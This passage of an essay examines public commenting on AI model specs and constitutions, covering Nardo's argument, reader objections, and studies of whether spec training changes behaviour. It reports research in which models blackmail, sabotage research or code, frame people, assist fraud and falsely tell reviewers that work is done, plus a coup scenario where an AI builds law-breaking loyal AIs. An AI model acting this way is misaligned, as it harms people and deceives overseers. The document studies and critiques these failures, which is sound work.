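| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI, though participants could add criteria | Yes, as a dataset | Yes, for two main areas | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | The organisers set the task; participants proposed rules | Yes, the proposed rules | Unclear; no criteria settled in advance | No |
| Anthropic's named commenters, 2026 | Anthropic | The commenters' names are | Unclear | No |

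The last column is the same in every row, so if a real say requires authority, none of the four exercises gave the public one. If influence is enough, the middle columns matter more, and the open form does worst on them. That is a problem because it was the only one of the four that anybody could join without an invitation. Before its next call for comment, OpenAI could promise to publish the comments, with the commenters' consent, and to explain why it rejected the most common proposals. It would keep its veto, but commenters could tell whether it had considered and rejected their proposals or never read them.

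## Should safety researchers spend time on comments, and which kinds can have an effect?

A safety researcher who spends a week on a comment has a week less for testing models for dangerous behaviour or talking to policymakers. In May 2026, Cleo Nardo argued in *Outsiders should focus on specs/constitutions (among other things)* that a comment is often worth the time. Nardo wanted safety researchers outside the labs to prioritise model specs for the next 12 months, but revised the title and text during the discussion to make clear that this was one task among several.

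In Nardo's own ranking, work on specs is in the third or fourth of four tiers, with tasks such as developing safety techniques and securing future funding. The first tier contains evaluating near-term risks and communicating with lab leaders and policymakers, and the second contains forecasting, threat modelling and stress-testing labs' arguments that their systems are safe. Someone who is good at first-tier work should probably keep doing it.

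### Why outsiders might be good at this

Nardo mainly argues that commenting is feasible. Commenters don't need to know machine learning or the lab's code and training methods, because a model spec's current text is public and written in ordinary language. An expert on any of the many subjects a spec covers can probably improve the relevant passage.

The lab can easily adopt outsiders' suggested wording by pasting a few sentences into a file. Adopting a new safety technique that outsiders invent takes more work, because the lab's engineers have to move it from open-source software to their own systems. Training a model on the revised text is expensive, but no more so than if an employee had written the revision.

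Nardo also thinks outsiders should avoid work where insiders have better tools. Lab employees can use unreleased models, have higher usage limits and don't pay for access. These advantages help them less with conceptual work, such as imagining new threats, and much of writing a spec is conceptual.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) supports part of Nardo's argument. In the study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. So human effort may now add little on failures that are easy to measure. Nardo's argument also depends on people still being better than AI at drafting rules, which the study didn't test.

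Finally, Nardo considers some topics, such as concentration of power, unsuitable for lab employees. This is probably because a good rule on that topic might have to restrict the employees' own company.

### Why the content might matter

Nardo's case for the importance of the work relies on Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, by Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson. They expect AI systems to advise political leaders, draft laws and run whole organisations. The companies that decide how those systems behave would then be a bit like an employer choosing the personality of most of the future workforce.

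In one of MacAskill and Davidson's examples, a general planning a coup tells an AI to create a new regiment of AIs that are loyal only to him and able to break the law. The AI obeys the law itself, but nobody has forbidden it to create AIs that don't, so it complies. In the other version, the AI recognises the plan, refuses and reports him. MacAskill and Davidson say the choice between the two designs matters a great deal, but they don't insist that the second is better.

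The main argument against MacAskill and Davidson is that companies have little choice about how their models behave. Customers will buy the models they like, armies will want models that fight, and users will get around any character they find annoying. MacAskill and Davidson accept that this narrows the options considerably. But they point out that constitutional crises are rare, so market pressure won't directly shape what a model does in one. They also think early models will influence what the public expects of later ones.

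Comments about rare situations probably have the best chance of having an effect. A rule about coups, for example, costs the company almost nothing in sales, and few customers will ever complain that it is missing.

### Objections from readers

One reader replied to Nardo that specs don't address any of the difficult problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) gave support to this worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, writing that most current models seemed pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about future ones. A better spec might only improve models that already behave fairly well.

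The answer in the discussion was that a spec describes how the next generation of models should behave, so that they don't cause a catastrophe and can help with tasks such as safety research and monitoring other models. This is a good reason to work on specs now, but it doesn't explain how to make a much more capable model follow one. It is also consistent with Nardo's decision to rank spec work below other things.

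Another reader said that Google DeepMind published almost nothing like a model spec for Gemini, and that OpenAI's Model Spec mentioned democracy only once, in an example about the Tiananmen Square protests. Claude's constitution already dealt with harmful concentrations of power, including cases where existing laws fail to prevent them. If so, Anthropic, the company most interested in the topic, needs help least. Outsiders would first have to persuade DeepMind to publish a spec and OpenAI that the topic belongs in its own.

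Another reply said that outsiders can only speculate about what would help, because they cannot run tests and get no feedback until the next public release. This is partly true. An outsider can put a draft passage into a public model's instructions and see whether the model gives the intended answers. That tests whether the wording is clear, but not what the model would learn from being trained on the passage.

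Taking part could also lend a lab credibility, which is the participation-washing problem again. Anthropic describes its listed commenters as having given "detailed feedback or discussion", not as having approved of the result, but a casual reader could miss the difference. Commenters can protect themselves by publishing what they sent and saying which parts the company rejected. They have good reason to refuse if a company demands silence in return for access.

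### Does changing the text change the model?

The most serious objection in the replies was that the real danger is a model that obeys no constraints, whatever its constitution contains. Whether this objection holds depends on how well training makes a model follow its constitution.

Anthropic uses the text of its constitution, which is about 20,000 words long, directly in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode with the Anthropic employee who leads work on Claude's personality.

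The best evidence that this helps comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used fictional tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

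A different dataset worked even better. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Training on this data reduced the rate to about 1%. The earlier approach needed about 28 times as much text to get the same result. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. This suggests that the constitution's content matters, although some of the gain may have come from giving Claude a second attempt.

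Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on a mix of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the constitution doesn't directly mention the test scenarios. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more discouraging result from a related method. The researchers made three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and gave the third no such documents. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not in safety.

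The versions differed as expected on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. The two versions trained on documents scored about the same on more realistic conversations, and all three scored about the same on tests where the model acts as an agent. The documents were fictional scenarios and did not explain the Model Spec, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. It shows that a model can absorb a lot of text about good behaviour without behaving much better.

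Anthropic has become more cautious too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That is a problem for rules about coups, which have to work in situations unlike anything in training.

OpenAI measures how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses or points in the spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

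| Model | Answers that complied with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The trend is encouraging, but the model that did the grading also got the highest score. Guo and Wolfe warn that older models were trained before parts of the current text existed, so some improvement was to be expected. The prompts are also mostly simple, everyday requests, so the scores are weak evidence about the rare situations where MacAskill and Davidson think character matters most.

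Models still do things that nobody would put in a spec. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in test scenarios. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* complains that models sometimes convince reviewers they have accomplished something when they haven't. Adding another sentence about honesty to the spec is unlikely to fix this, so it calls for a fault report rather than a comment on the text.

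None of these experiments compared two models trained on specs that differed by a single clause, though that comparison would be the most useful to a commenter. A new clause can probably change a model's behaviour in ordinary cases if the company trains on it, but it is much less certain that the model would follow it in an emergency.

### Four ways to send a comment

| Route | Who can use it | What the sender may learn | Evidence of an effect |
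|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | Anyone, while it is open | Usually nothing | OpenAI credits forms in general, but no particular comment |
| Public critique | Anyone | Reactions from staff and other readers | A correction to a list of risks in 2025 |
| Draft passage sent to an employee | Anyone with a contact | Perhaps a direct answer | Nardo recommends it but cites no accepted passage |
| Invited review | People the company chooses | The authors' views, in discussion | Names in the acknowledgements |

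A public question led to a small correction in 2025. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz recalls asking on Twitter why the new Spec's list of risks seemed to leave out misaligned goals. The omission turned out to be a copy-editing mistake, though other readers had thought up reasons for it, and OpenAI agreed that the item belonged there. A private form might have produced the same correction, but nobody outside OpenAI would have known about it.

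Nardo prefers a more personal route, in which the outsider writes a passage, explains why it would help, gets feedback from experienced safety researchers, and sends it to someone at the lab who works on the spec. At OpenAI, any employee may propose an edit, so that person could submit the passage directly. This route favours people who already know someone at a lab. For everyone else, the best substitute is a public critique that includes a ready-made passage, which an employee can find and copy.

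The precedent for invited review is Claude's constitution, which lists 17 outside commenters, including the safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, the Catholic bishop Paul Tighe, and MacAskill and Davidson. Anthropic's acknowledgement doesn't connect any of them to a specific passage, and MacAskill and Davidson don't describe any edit of their own in their essay on AI character. Of the four routes, detailed discussion with a document's authors seems the most likely to change it, but the public record can't confirm that it changed this one.

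For experts with the technical skills and the access, assessing a lab from the inside is probably a better use of time than commenting on its model spec. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. People in these positions can examine how a company trains and monitors its models, which a commenter on the text cannot do.

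### An example: is the published Spec complete?

Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, raised a good test case in 2025. The new Model Spec required models to keep certain instructions confidential, including "non-public OpenAI policies". Kokotajlo worried that this allowed OpenAI to have a fuller, secret spec and train its models to conceal it. He didn't object to hiding a developer's instructions for a particular app, but thought the public should know the fundamental goals.

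He also proposed that OpenAI commit to publishing "the exact literal spec that we use for our alignment process" and keeping it up to date. If someone then discovered that the company had secretly trained its models to promote certain products, for example, it would be clear that OpenAI had broken its word.

An OpenAI researcher informally assured Mowshowitz that the published Spec was the full final one, and that the missing details were adjustments made during training to suit particular models and would be added in time. A follow-up commenter, evidently Kokotajlo, asked OpenAI to say so officially and promise that it would stay true, since otherwise the company could start keeping a secret spec the following year without breaking any commitment. The commenter also asked for openness about models that OpenAI uses only internally, because a public spec offers little reassurance if a more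 powerful model is automating the company's research or lobbying under different rules.

OpenAI's later statements address some of this. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the Spec is "not a complete writeup" of its training or of every internal policy distinction. OpenAI does intend it to include all the high-level policies that matter for evaluating models, and to be fully consistent with how the company intends them to behave. Its commitments on objectivity and on not optimising answers for revenue also cover part of Kokotajlo's worry about hidden agendas. But these statements fall short of the exact text he asked for.

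It remains unclear whether the Spec covers models that OpenAI keeps for itself. Guo and Wolfe describe the Spec as guiding behaviour across ChatGPT and the API, the service through which developers use OpenAI's models. On GitHub, OpenAI says the Spec covers the models underlying its products. Neither description mentions internal models.

Kokotajlo's comment was still useful because he quoted a clause and proposed a replacement, so anyone can compare his request with what OpenAI later wrote. A commitment of this kind would also help employees. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* points out that a whistleblower who discovers a hidden training target is in a stronger position if the company has publicly ruled it out.

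### How to write a comment that people can check

Suppose a spec has no rule against helping to build an AI that is loyal to one person and willing to break the law, as in the story of the general. A commenter could do the following.

1. Record the version and section, and quote the nearest existing rule. For OpenAI's document, the archive on GitHub makes later comparison easy.
2. Write a realistic request that exposes the gap. Here an officer might ask for training instructions that make a regiment's AI obey him even when his orders are illegal. OpenAI says it wants rules that let a reader judge clearly whether an answer to such a request complies.
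3. Draft one or two sentences to fill the gap, give the reason, and say whether developers or users may override them. Nardo advises choosing a topic the lab hasn't yet considered, since it is hard to argue a lab out of a settled judgement. Nardo also advises against using the name "Claude" in drafts, presumably because a future model might learn from them as if they were official.
4. Add one answer that follows the rule, one that breaks it, and a sentence on how to tell them apart. Guo and Wolfe's test prompts come with short grading notes of this kind. Ask two people to grade the answers separately, and rewrite the rule if they disagree.
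5. Check that a model could actually follow the rule. Forethought warns of "a fake guardrail", a rule that looks protective but concerns something only company policy can control. A model can refuse to write the officer's instructions, but it can't stop the company from selling him a different model.
6. Put the request to current models several times and save the answers with the date.
7. Publish all of this, and send it through any open form and to any employee who works on the spec.

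The commenter can compare the next version of the spec with the old one and repeat the request when a new model is released. If the spec now includes the rule but the model's answers haven't changed, the problem is now in the training rather than the wording, and the commenter can use the saved answers to report it.
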